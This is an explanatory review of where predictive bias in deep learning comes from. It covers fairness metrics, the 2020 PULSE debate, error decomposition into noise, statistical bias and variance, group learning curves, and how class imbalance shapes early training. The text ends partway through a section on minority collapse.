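# Where predictive bias in deep learning comes from: imbalanced data, algorithm design and task requirements

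## What is a biased prediction, and why is its source disputed?

A model has predictive bias when its errors or outputs differ systematically between groups of people and the difference is unfair given the model's purpose. A group means people who share an attribute such as sex, age or skin type. The standard example is a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three systems that classify the gender of a face in a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, according to the survey *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019).

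Few researchers doubt that such gaps exist, but they disagree about where the gaps come from. One possible source is the data, which may contain far more examples of some people than of others. Another is the design of the algorithm, which includes the model's structure and how engineers train it. A third is the task, meaning the choice of what the model should predict and for what purpose. Engineers who blame the data will collect more photographs, but they may decide that this won't help if they think the task is the source.

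### How a deep network learns to predict

A deep network turns an input, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, into a score, such as a 60% probability that the lesion is malignant. It does this through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and an adjustable constant, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer.

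To train the network, engineers need examples with labels, which are the right answers: thousands of photographs, each with the verdict "malignant" or "benign". A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the network's score for one example lies from its label, and training lowers the average of that loss over all $n$ examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

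Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and constants, $x_i$ for an input, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's score and $y_i$ for the label. The gradient of $L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The computer moves $\theta$ a small step in the opposite direction, usually after estimating the gradient from a small batch of examples, and repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers set the hyperparameters themselves, including the number of layers, the step size and when to stop training. They also pick a decision threshold, the score above which the system acts, for instance by sending the patient to a specialist.

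This procedure, called standard training or empirical risk minimisation, has no fairness criterion. A group that makes up 5% of the examples contributes 5% of the terms in the average. Du and colleagues write that if the network cannot fit everyone equally well, it will fit the majority.

### Other things that go by the name of bias

The constant that each unit in a neural network adds to its sum is called its "bias term", and it has nothing to do with fairness. Statisticians call an estimate biased when it is off in a consistent direction, and a model too rigid to fit the pattern in its data is biased in this sense. In the philosophical paper *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) gives the example of a sample of people whose average height is 210 cm, drawn from a population that averages 170 cm. The estimate is badly biased, but it does nobody an injustice. Statistical bias becomes a moral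 matter when its effects fall on some people and not others, and when something they need depends on it. Researchers do not always keep these senses separate. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) sorts the field's uses of "bias" into themes, and in several of them, such as work on classification algorithms or on systematic prediction error, the word means a purely technical obstacle.

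Groups are also easy to confuse with classes, which are the answers a classifier can give. *Deep social neuroscience*, a review of neural networks in the study of the social brain, gives the example of a network that learns to tell happy faces from sad ones. If the training set has more happy faces than sad ones, the classes are imbalanced. If it has equal numbers of each but most of the faces belong to White people, the classes are balanced but the racial groups are not. The network will then probably do worse on Black people's faces, even though race has no bearing on the label.

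Researchers also use the word "bias" for two different problems. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) found both in the 415 papers they read for *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*. In some papers a model is biased if it performs worse for one group, and in others if its predictions depend on group membership, whether or not they are correct. Several papers cite one problem as their motivation and then work on the other.

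### Measuring a gap

An invented example shows the difference. A model screens two groups of 1,000 people each for a disease. It gives each person a score of either 60% or 10%, and the clinic refers everyone who scores above a threshold of 50%. The base rate of the disease is 40% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | A: ill | A: healthy | B: ill | B: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referred (score 60%) | 360 | 240 | 120 | 80 |
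| Not referred (score 10%) | 40 | 360 | 80 | 720 |

These two small confusion tables, which set predictions against the truth, are enough to compute all the usual measures.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct decisions / everyone) | 720/1,000 = 72% | 840/1,000 = 84% | 12 points |
| Positive predictions (referred / everyone) | 600/1,000 = 60% | 200/1,000 = 20% | 40 points |
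| True positive rate (referred / ill) | 360/400 = 90% | 120/200 = 60% | 30 points |
| False positive rate (referred / healthy) | 240/600 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% | 30 points |
| Ill among those who score 60% | 360/600 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% | 0 |
| Ill among those who score 10% | 40/400 = 10% | 80/800 = 10% | 0 |

The group gap is the difference between groups on the chosen measure. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for the group that fares worst, here 72%. Demographic parity requires that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, and the model misses it by 40 points. Du and colleagues give a looser version, which requires only that the lower rate be at least 0.8 of the higher; here it is a third. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and the model has neither. Calibration requires that a score correspond to the same probability in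 every group. The model is perfectly calibrated, so a score of 60% goes with a 60% chance of illness in both A and B.

Judged by accuracy, the model is biased against group A. But an ill person in group B has a 40% chance of going home without a referral, against 10% in group A, and for a dangerous disease that is surely the gap that matters. The numbers alone are not enough to decide which measure should count. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model also cannot in general satisfy both calibration and equalized odds. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, is a real case of the same pattern. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, notes that it was calibrated and still had nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for White ones. He would treat all such measures as diagnostics, signs that a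 decision system may be discriminatory, and never as constraints to satisfy.

### The exchange of June 2020

On 19 June 2020 a Twitter user posted an online demonstration of PULSE, a system from Duke University that turns a pixelated face into a sharp one. The next day another user fed it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the tweets that followed.

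PULSE cannot recover detail that the pixelation destroyed. It searches through the faces that a ready-made image generator can produce until it finds one that matches the input when shrunk. Many different faces would match. Brad Wyble of Penn State University tweeted that the Obama picture showed the dangers of bias in AI (Synced, 2020). Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, replied, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." The generator had learned from Flickr portraits, mostly of white people. LeCun wrote that if the exact same system were trained on a dataset from Senegal, everyone would look African. Gebru, who by then co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had heard this argument too often. "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias," she answered in a tweet archived in the AI Incident Database.

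LeCun denied that data were the only cause of bias and listed five: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and the deployment. His case for putting data first was historical. Until a few years earlier, engineers had designed a system's features by hand, which built in their assumptions, whereas deep networks learn their features from raw inputs. He argued that choosing one generic architecture over another does not bias a system towards people of a certain type, so the bias comes mostly from the data, and the efficient remedy is to equalise how often each category appears in training. PULSE's makers also blamed their training data. With a more diverse set, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, a news item in the newsletter The Batch, the system's accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%.

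Gebru referred LeCun to a tutorial she had co-taught rather than arguing the point at length on Twitter. Others argued it there. Yoav Goldberg wrote that a completely unbiased dataset is practically impossible, and that systems had repeatedly amplified small biases in their data. Alex Rubinsteyn observed that equalising the categories is itself an algorithmic choice. Charles Isbell thought the talk of data moved responsibility away from designers and gave them less reason to examine the assumptions in their designs. El Mahdi El Mhamdi gave the example of a system trained on the whole American population. A squared loss, which favours the average, will make almost everyone look white, while an absolute loss, which favours the median, might make more people look Black. The example is shaky, because the median of a population with a large majority lies inside the majority. But the general point,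 that the objective determines what a system does with an ambiguous input, turned out to be right.

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, showed why with cats and dogs. Suppose 80% of the animals are dogs, and the blurred image is so poor that even the most cat-like blur is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule the probability of a dog is then still at least

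$$\frac{0.8 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A system that maximises accuracy will therefore draw a dog every time. The data are four-fifths dogs and the output is all dogs.

Their experiments came out much the same way. With a generator trained on 80% dogs and inputs of 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs but only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. With the proportions reversed, it got 123 of 125 dogs and one of 500 cats wrong. These results confirm LeCun's Senegal prediction on animals. The team also tried posterior sampling, an algorithm that draws at random from the plausible originals in proportion to their probability. On the mostly-dog data, it got 70 of 125 cats (56%) and 59 of 500 dogs (12%) wrong, so changing the algorithm narrowed the gap in error rates a great deal without removing it.

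Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024) later ran the test on human faces in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*. They trained five upsampling systems twice, once on about 87,000 photographs spread roughly evenly over seven race categories and once on a subset of about 20,000 in which more than 80% of the faces were labelled White. Training on the balanced set improved every fairness score, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the algorithm. The share of test faces that changed race category in the output fell from 68% to 36% for DDRM, but only from 65% to 59% for PULSE and from 33% to 31% for posterior sampling. Given blurred images with no information about race, PULSE produced almost only White faces after training on the skewed set. After training on the balanced set, it produced no White faces, and the classifier labelled almost all of its output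 Southeast Asian or Latino Hispanic. No system passed a statistical test of fairness, even with balanced data. The balanced set was also more than four times larger, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of data.

### Hooker's argument, and the task as a source

Sara Hooker made the fullest case against LeCun's view the following year, in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), which called the impartial model a myth. She pointed out that machine learning researchers readily accept that architecture, loss function, optimiser and hyperparameters affect accuracy on test data, and that it would be odd if they affected nothing else. She cited experiments in which compressing a network, or training it with privacy protection, hurt performance most for underrepresented groups. In other experiments, networks learned rare features late, so stopping training early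 also affects groups unequally.

She also argues that repairing the data requires knowing which attributes cause the problem and having labels for all of them and their proxies. This is seldom feasible for large collections of images or text, and people often find requests for their race or gender intrusive. Changing the model may take less work. Blaming the data is also convenient for model designers, because it makes bias someone else's responsibility.

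Hooker and LeCun disagree less than the tone of their debate suggests. Hooker's explanation of why design matters starts from skewed data, in which a few features are common and many are rare. Design then determines how much of the error falls on the rare features. Most of her evidence therefore concerns design making an existing imbalance worse, rather than creating a gap where no imbalance existed.

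Neither of them focuses on the task. *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*, a letter in The Batch prompted by the exchange, describes a hypothetical lender whose data is perfectly unbiased but whose system still produces biased outcomes because of what the lender wants it to optimise. Stinson gives a real case that involved no machine learning. In 2020 school boards around Toronto assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet started two weeks late, and the overwhelming majority of pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. Alphabetical order is harmless at a conference registration desk, but it became unfair when the boards used it to allocate something scarce. They could not have solved the problem by correcting the data, because the data was just the children's names.

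### How others have divided the sources

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) groups types of bias under data and algorithms. Most of the many types it lists concern data, such as historical bias, which is present in the world before anyone samples it, and representation bias, which comes from how the data are sampled. The survey reserves "algorithmic bias" for bias that is absent from the input data and "added purely by the algorithm". That definition is too narrow for the cats and dogs example, where the data were already imbalanced and the algorithm enlarged the imbalance. Aggregation bias, the harm of fitting one model to groups that differ, looks like the result of a decision about the model, but the survey lists it under data while acknowledging that it can occur when every group is equally represented.

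Later schemes divide the sources of bias more finely. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, groups five sources identified by the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London into three classes, only one of which is data. Stinson instead organizes sources by stage of work, from problem selection through data collection, algorithm design and model building to use, and separates where a bias is located from who is to blame for it. *Model Selection’s Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (2021) adds the choice of which trained model to keep, a step that most schemes omit.

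Practitioners mostly name the data. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, published that December, searched the web for blog posts, reports and technical articles, kept 65 documents and marked 231 passages about the causes of unfairness. These were the five most frequent:

| Cause | Passages | Documents |
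|---|---|---|
| Data and representation | 112 | 36 |
| Algorithm or model design | 48 | 26 |
| Human judgment | 28 | 15 |
| Gaps in evaluation and transparency | 8 | 6 |
| Societal or structural bias | 7 | 6 |

The count measures opinion, so the 112 passages do not show that data cause more than twice as much bias as design does. A cause that is easy to see and explain will be mentioned often whether or not it causes most of the bias, and a single document can supply many passages. The count also depends on how causes are categorized. Nguyen and colleagues file "proxy biases" under data, although using a stand-in for the quantity one cares about is often a decision about the task.

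It is harder to establish how much each source contributes to bias. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a 2026 position paper, argues that engineers still measure bias after training and then try successive corrections because they have no theory for predicting which change to the data would produce the behaviour they want.

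## How can a gap between groups be traced to its source?

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proposed finding the source of a gap between groups before trying to correct it. They split each group's average error into noise, statistical bias and variance, and compared these parts between groups. Engineers can reduce a difference in noise by measuring more about people, a difference in statistical bias by changing the model, and a difference in variance by collecting more examples.

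### Noise, statistical bias and variance

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days each patient will stay. Two patients with identical records may stay for different lengths of time, so no model that uses only the records can be right about both. With a squared loss, the best prediction $y^*$ is the average stay of all patients with the same record. Noise is the error that remains even if the model predicts $y^*$.

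A real model learns from one particular sample of past patients, and another sample would have produced a slightly different model. Imagine training on many such samples and averaging the predictions for one record to get $\bar{y}$. Statistical bias is the squared distance between $\bar{y}$ and $y^*$, and it is large when the model is too rigid to fit the real pattern. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual predictions and $\bar{y}$. If $Y$ is the actual stay and $\hat{y}_D$ is the prediction of the model trained on sample $D$, then

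$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat{y}_D)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-y^*)^2\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(y^*-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{statistical bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{y}-\hat{y}_D)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Averaging over everyone in a group gives that group's noise $N$, statistical bias $B$ and variance $V$. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

$$\big|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\big|$$

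In an invented example, all patients in a group have the same record, and there are only two possible training samples. Patients in group A stay 4 or 6 days with equal probability, and the model predicts 4 days after training on one sample and 6 after training on the other. Patients in group B stay 6 or 10 days, and the model predicts 5 or 9, depending on the sample.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
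|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction (days) | 5 | 8 | |
| Average prediction (days) | 5 | 7 | |
| Noise | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Statistical bias | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean squared error | 2 | 9 | 7 |

For group B, the model can be wrong by 1, 5, 3 or 1 days, and the squares of these errors average 9, which matches the group's total. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, group B's error would still be 4, compared with 1 for group A.

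The differences can be positive or negative, so they can also cancel. If group A had more noise and group B had more variance by the same amount, the two groups would have equal errors, and someone who compared only the errors would see no problem.

In Chen and colleagues' formula for classification, where a decision is either right or wrong, the noise term depends partly on the model. Suppose that "ill" is the best answer for a certain kind of patient and is wrong 20% of the time. A model that always gives this answer has an error rate of 20%, all of it noise. If only 70% of the possible training samples lead the model to this answer, the error rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%. Variance accounts for 30 of these percentage points, which leaves 8 for noise, although the illness is as unpredictable as before. A coefficient in the formula makes this adjustment. Variance can even lower the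 error when most of the possible models are wrong about a patient and a model that differs from them is right.

### The remedy for each part

If the groups differ in noise, the remedy is to measure additional variables, because noise is irreducible only for the inputs the model already has. For example, a blood test might distinguish the patients who will stay 6 days from those who will stay 10. If the groups differ in statistical bias, the remedy is a more flexible model, or at least a different kind. If they differ in variance, the remedy is more examples, especially from the group with the higher variance.

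Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, a model without new information can equalise the expected errors only if it has more statistical bias or variance than the best possible predictor. They write that most fairness methods do this. For instance, randomising some predictions for the better-served group increases that group's variance until its errors match the other group's. Researchers call this "levelling down". *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) warns that in medicine it may violate the principle of doing no harm, and recommends reporting the model's performance for each group alongside the gap.

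### Group learning curves

To find out whether more examples would help, Chen and colleagues train a model on small parts of the data, then on larger parts, and record each group's error. They fit a curve to the results:

$$\text{error} = \alpha\, n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples from the group, $\alpha$ sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that error shrinks as $n$ grows. The floor $\delta$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, made up of noise and the model's remaining statistical bias.

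If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the first term is $1/\sqrt{400} = 5\%$ for a group with 400 examples and $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 1\%$ for a group with 10,000. If $\delta$ is 2% for both, their errors are 7% and 3%, and increasing the smaller group's data 25-fold, to 10,000 examples, would remove the 4-point gap. But if $\delta$ is 5% for the smaller group, its error is 10% and the gap is 7 points, of which 3 would remain even if both groups had the same number of examples, however large.

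### Income, mortality and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. The first contains 32,561 census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and withheld each person's sex from it. It missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Among people who earned less, it wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of men and 3.3% of women.

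Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. According to the fitted curves, unlimited data would narrow it from 6 points to about 4. The gap in false positive rates would stay at about 8 points, so more records of the same kind would not reduce it.

Better variables might reduce the gap between women and men. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the available variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories.

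The second task was to predict which of 25,879 intensive care patients would die in hospital, using word frequencies in the clinical notes from their first 48 hours. White patients made up about 71% of the total, but the model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3%. Death rates do not explain the pattern either, because Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had very different error rates. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Collecting more notes did not seem likely to help these patients, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed medical histories.

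The third dataset has 13,244 book reviews, and the task is to predict the star rating from the text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for reviews of women's books and 0.224 for reviews of men's books. Enlarging the whole dataset lowered both errors but preserved the difference. Chen and colleagues then held the reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added only reviews of women's books, and the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. They conclude that collecting more data on the underrepresented group might eliminate the gap. The test is not a clean comparison, though, because it left out most of the reviews of men's books, which probably raised the error for those books, and it used linear regression, while the original figures came from a random forest.

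The fitted floors for book reviews were 0.0011 for men and 0.0013 for women, so Chen and colleagues infer that noise hardly contributes to the gap. Floors this low are hard to believe, because they would mean that a model with enough data could predict almost every rating exactly from the text. Two readers can easily write much the same review, with one giving three stars and the other four.

### How reliable are the curves?

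A model that serves everyone also learns about each group from the others. When Chen and colleagues tried a separate classifier for each group, error rates rose in both. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore added a second term to the curve, which depends on the total number of examples $m$ from all groups:

$$\text{error} = \alpha\, n^{-\beta} + \kappa\, m^{-\lambda} + \delta$$

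Here $n$ still counts only the group's own examples, and $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ have the same roles for the total number of examples as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have for the group's. For photographs of animals and vehicles, the total made almost no difference, and $\beta$ was 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles, close to the 0.5 in the example above. For book reviews, online courses and income, the total mattered more than the number of examples from the group.

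The same team warns that quite different parameter values can fit the same data. They used pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to calculate how to divide a new collection of 40,000 reviews between history and fantasy. Across ten random pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0% to 82%.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found power-law fits so unstable on images and text that they used straight lines instead. Some of these lines were flat. For example, a chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its final round of training included only older patients or none.

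Error does not always fall steadily as data grows, either. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves on 265 datasets, mostly small tables, and found that about 14% of the curves either rose at some point or did not show diminishing returns throughout. The share was 3.0% for random forests and 5.3% for logistic regression, but 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks. Chen and colleagues mainly used random forests and logistic regression, so their good fits are weak evidence that the method will work for deep networks.

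Models can also improve at different speeds for different groups. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 language models with increasing computing budgets and compared their losses on national varieties of written English. As the budget grew, the relative gap to American English narrowed for Canadian English and widened for Sri Lankan and Nigerian English. On one training set, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but at the largest budget Nigerian English was about 5% behind American English and Singaporean English about 2%. Varieties with more English speakers online generally improved faster. More data only partly explains these differences, since *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that enlarging the model while holding the data constant also widens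 the gap for some varieties.

These are relative gaps, which can grow while absolute gaps shrink. If one group's error falls from 4% to 1% and another's from 2% to 0.25%, the difference drops from 2 percentage points to 0.75, but the ratio rises from 2 to 4.

### Telling noise from statistical bias

Variance is the easiest part to estimate. Engineers can resample the data, retrain the model many times and see how much its predictions change, though this takes a lot of computation for a large network. To measure noise directly, they would need to compare outcomes among many people with identical inputs. This is possible when the inputs are three yes-or-no questions, which allow only eight combinations, but every photograph or clinical note is practically unique. When a network gets one wrong, engineers usually cannot tell whether the answer was missing from the input or the network failed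 to find it. The learning curve cannot separate these two sources of error, because $\delta$ includes both.

Noise is hard to estimate even in ordinary tabular data. In the income study, Chen and colleagues estimated it by comparing each person with the most similar others in the data, and got 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. Another method, based on the distance between the two classes, gave 0.1–4.0% for men and 0.1–2.7% for women. The two ranges for men do not overlap, so at least one must be wrong. Both methods indicate that men's incomes are probably harder to predict.

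Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one because, with a squared loss, noise is the same for both and cancels out. After engineers subtract the variance, any remaining change in the gap must come from statistical bias, so they can show that a new model fits a group better than the old one. If every model they try leaves the gap unchanged, noise becomes a plausible explanation, but a better model may still exist.

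Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, use a two-part division instead. They first ask how accurate the best possible classifier could be while meeting a given fairness requirement, and then how far an actual model falls short of that limit. On standard tabular datasets, the best fairness methods came close to the limit, so a better algorithm could gain little. When the groups had different patterns of missing values, the limit itself was lower. However, calculating the limit requires the full distribution of the data, which nobody knows for photographs or text.

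### What the method takes for granted

The decomposition treats the recorded labels as the truth, so a model that reproduces unfair records will appear to have little error. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in labels. This limitation is easy to overlook because researchers often call ordinary noise "label bias", as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out. The method also assumes that a difference in errors is unfair, and its forecasts assume that new examples will come from the same population as the old ones.

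A difference in noise can arise even when every group is measured with equal care. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, showed that adding the same amount of random error to everyone's measurements can create a gap, even with infinite data. For example, when a test measures skill imperfectly, a very high score is partly luck, so the best guess at a person's skill lies between the score and the general average. These guesses will be systematically too low for a group whose skill is far above average. In Khani and Liang's experiments on real data, the added error widened the gap only where the groups had different distributions.

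### Than's three theorems

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, presents three theorems on why gaps may be unavoidable. They concern the task, finite data and the class of models, which correspond roughly to noise, variance and statistical bias. Than uses "task" to mean how predictable the outcome is, rather than the choice of what to predict.

The first theorem takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a group makes up a share $p$ of the population and has error $e_b$, while everyone else has error $e_r$. Write $\varepsilon = e_r/e_b$, so that $\varepsilon = 1$ means equal errors. The average error is

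$$a = p\,e_b + (1-p)\,e_r = \big[p + (1-p)\,\varepsilon\big]\,e_b$$

If $\varepsilon$ is at most 1, the bracket is at least $\varepsilon$. The group's error $e_b$ also cannot be lower than its irreducible error $e_b^*$. Therefore

$$a \geq \varepsilon\, e_b^*$$

If $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1, dropping the first term in the bracket gives $a \geq (1-p)\,\varepsilon\, e_b^*$.

Suppose the irreducible error is 20% for a tenth of people and 2% for the rest. The best possible average error is then 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. Equalizing the error rates would raise everyone else's error to at least 20% without helping the worse-off tenth. Even raising the others' error to 10%, half that of the worse-off group, would bring the average to 11%. Only more informative inputs can reduce the worse-off group's error below 20%.

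Irreducible error has to differ between the groups to force a choice between accuracy and equality, as in the result that Chen and colleagues proved eight years before Than. Than's conclusion that any irreducible error forces this choice is too strong. If both groups have an irreducible error of 5%, the best predictor has a 5% error for both, and equality requires no loss of accuracy. Than's formula adds a lower bound on the loss when the errors do differ. The proof also assumes that the inputs reveal who belongs to the group. Otherwise, the most accurate predictor might have more than the lowest possible error for the group because this reduces the error for everyone else.

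The second theorem covers noiseless tasks, for which a perfect predictor exists. For any learning algorithm and any number of examples $n$, Than constructs such a task on which the expected ratio of the error outside the group to the error inside it is at least 1/4. If the error inside is below a chosen threshold $c$, the ratio uses $c$ instead, to avoid dividing by zero. The bound is compatible with equal errors, since equal errors above the threshold give a ratio of 1.

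To prove the bound, Than divides the people outside the group into at least $2n$ types and assigns each type a label by tossing a coin. A sample of $n$ people can include at most half of the types. Any algorithm has to guess the labels of the rest and will be wrong half the time, so the error outside the group averages at least ½ × ½ = ¼. The error inside the group is at most 1, so dividing by it cannot lower this figure. By itself, the bound shows only that no algorithm can learn every noise-free task from limited data, which is the "no free lunch" principle.

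Than's construction does contain a disparity, but the bound does not capture it. Everyone inside the group has the same label, so a sensible algorithm will quickly learn to classify them correctly while it keeps guessing about many of the others. The high error therefore falls on people outside the group, who may be 90% of the population. That does not fit Than's explanation that small groups have higher error because samples contain too few of their members. The learning curves for 400 and 10,000 examples demonstrate the effect Than describes much more directly.

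Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially many examples, reasoning that the worst-case error cannot fall faster than the threshold $c$. But $c$ is only part of how Than measures the ratio. Changing $c$ does not change the algorithm's mistakes, so it cannot change how many examples the algorithm needs.

The third theorem is derived in the same way as the first, but its floor is the lowest error that any model of the chosen kind can achieve on the group. If the true pattern in the group is a curve and the engineers only consider straight lines, this floor will be above zero even with unlimited, noise-free data. Than suggests that some of the gaps in large language models may arise this way, but does not measure the floor for any model. Measuring it would not be enough to show that the choice of model caused a gap, because the floor also includes the noise in the group's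 data. To separate the effect of the model from the noise, one would need to know how well the best possible predictor of any kind could do.

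## How do imbalanced data lead to unequal errors?

"Imbalanced data" can refer to four problems. Classes may differ in size (class imbalance), and so may groups (group imbalance). Label and group can also be correlated, so that, for example, a person's sex helps predict the diagnosis. Finally, the images or labels may be worse for one group. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) point out in *Gender Shades* that default camera settings often expose light skin better than dark skin.

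Poor quality does not show up when engineers count their examples, but the other problems do. Each of these invented training sets has 1,000 patients:

| Training set | Men, ill | Men, healthy | Women, ill | Women, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance only | 50 | 450 | 50 | 450 |
| Group imbalance only | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| Correlation only | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 |

The set in the bottom row has equal numbers of women and men, and equal numbers of ill and healthy people, but 90% of the men are ill, compared with 10% of the women. Checking sex and diagnosis separately would miss this imbalance, and a model could reach 90% accuracy by predicting diagnosis from sex alone.

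### How the majority dominates early training

Suppose that 95% of the photographs in a training set show benign lesions and 5% show malignant ones. A model that always answers "benign" is 95% accurate and misses every cancer. Standard training tends to pass through something close to this model, because the average loss weights each class by its size:

$$L = 0.95\,L_{\text{benign}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{malignant}}$$

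The gradient has the same weights. If typical photographs from both classes have equally large gradients, the benign class contributes up to 19 times as much to each step as the other class.

At first the network has no features that separate the two kinds of lesion, but it can quickly lower the loss by giving every photograph a score of about 5%, the share of malignant lesions in the data. With a decision threshold of 50%, it then classifies every lesion as benign. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) derives this phase exactly for simple linear networks, and suggests that this phase helps explain why networks initially fail to learn about minority classes.

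The minority can even lose ground. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, worked out when this happens. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the majority's and minority's contributions to the gradient, $\alpha$ the angle between them, and $C$ the length of $g_A$ divided by the length of $g_B$. A small training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,(g_A + g_B)$, which changes the minority's loss by about

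$$-\eta\; g_B \cdot (g_A + g_B) = -\eta\,\lVert g_B\rVert^2\,(1 + C\cos\alpha)$$

The minority's loss therefore falls only if $1 + C\cos\alpha$ is positive. When the contributions are equally long, $C = 1$ and the condition holds unless they point in exactly opposite directions. When $C = 19$, the angle must be below about 93°. Early in training the angle is often much larger, because lowering every score reduces the loss for the benign class and increases it for the malignant one. The majority's loss then falls while the minority's rises.

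Francazi and colleagues trained a network on data with 60 majority examples for every minority example. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), accuracy rose to 100% for the majority class and fell to zero for the minority. They call this the "minority initial drop". When they trained a second network with the two classes' gradients rescaled to equal length at every step, the drop disappeared. Within about 200 epochs, this network passed the best performance that ordinary training reached in 3,500.

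Making the two classes' parts of the step equal in length did not remove the drop when the team estimated the gradient from small batches, as engineers normally do. A batch of 40 photographs from the 95-to-5 dataset contains on average 38 benign lesions and 2 malignant ones. An average over 2 examples is about 4.4 times as noisy as an average over 38, so the minority's part of the step often points in a poor direction. The drop went away once every batch held equal numbers from each class, a form of resampling.

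This work is about classes, but the algebra holds for any division of the examples, including by sex or skin type. The angle is likely to be different for such groups, however. In the training set with only group imbalance, men and women are ill equally often. If the disease also looks alike in both, a step that helps men will usually help women too, so there is no reason to expect a drop. A small group is more at risk when the correct answers for its members differ from those for the majority, or when the model must use different features to recognise the same disease in them.

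Class size is also only a rough guide to how fast a model will learn a class. Francazi and colleagues found that the ratio of gradient lengths controls the speed, and that this ratio tracks the class sizes reasonably well only at the start of training. A class that is harder to recognise could create the same disparity without being rare.

### Minority collapse

The initial drop fades with enough training, but *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) identifies a problem that remains. The last layer of a classifier has one set of weights for each class, which can be pictured as an arrow. The network turns an image into a list of features, which can also be pictured as an arrow, and compares it with each class's arrow to get the scores.

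Fang and colleagues simplified the network by ignoring how the earlier layers compute the features. They let the features take any values within a limit on their average size, and limited the last layer's weights similarly. When all classes have the same number of examples, the best solution spreads the class vectors as far apart as possible. For ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96°.

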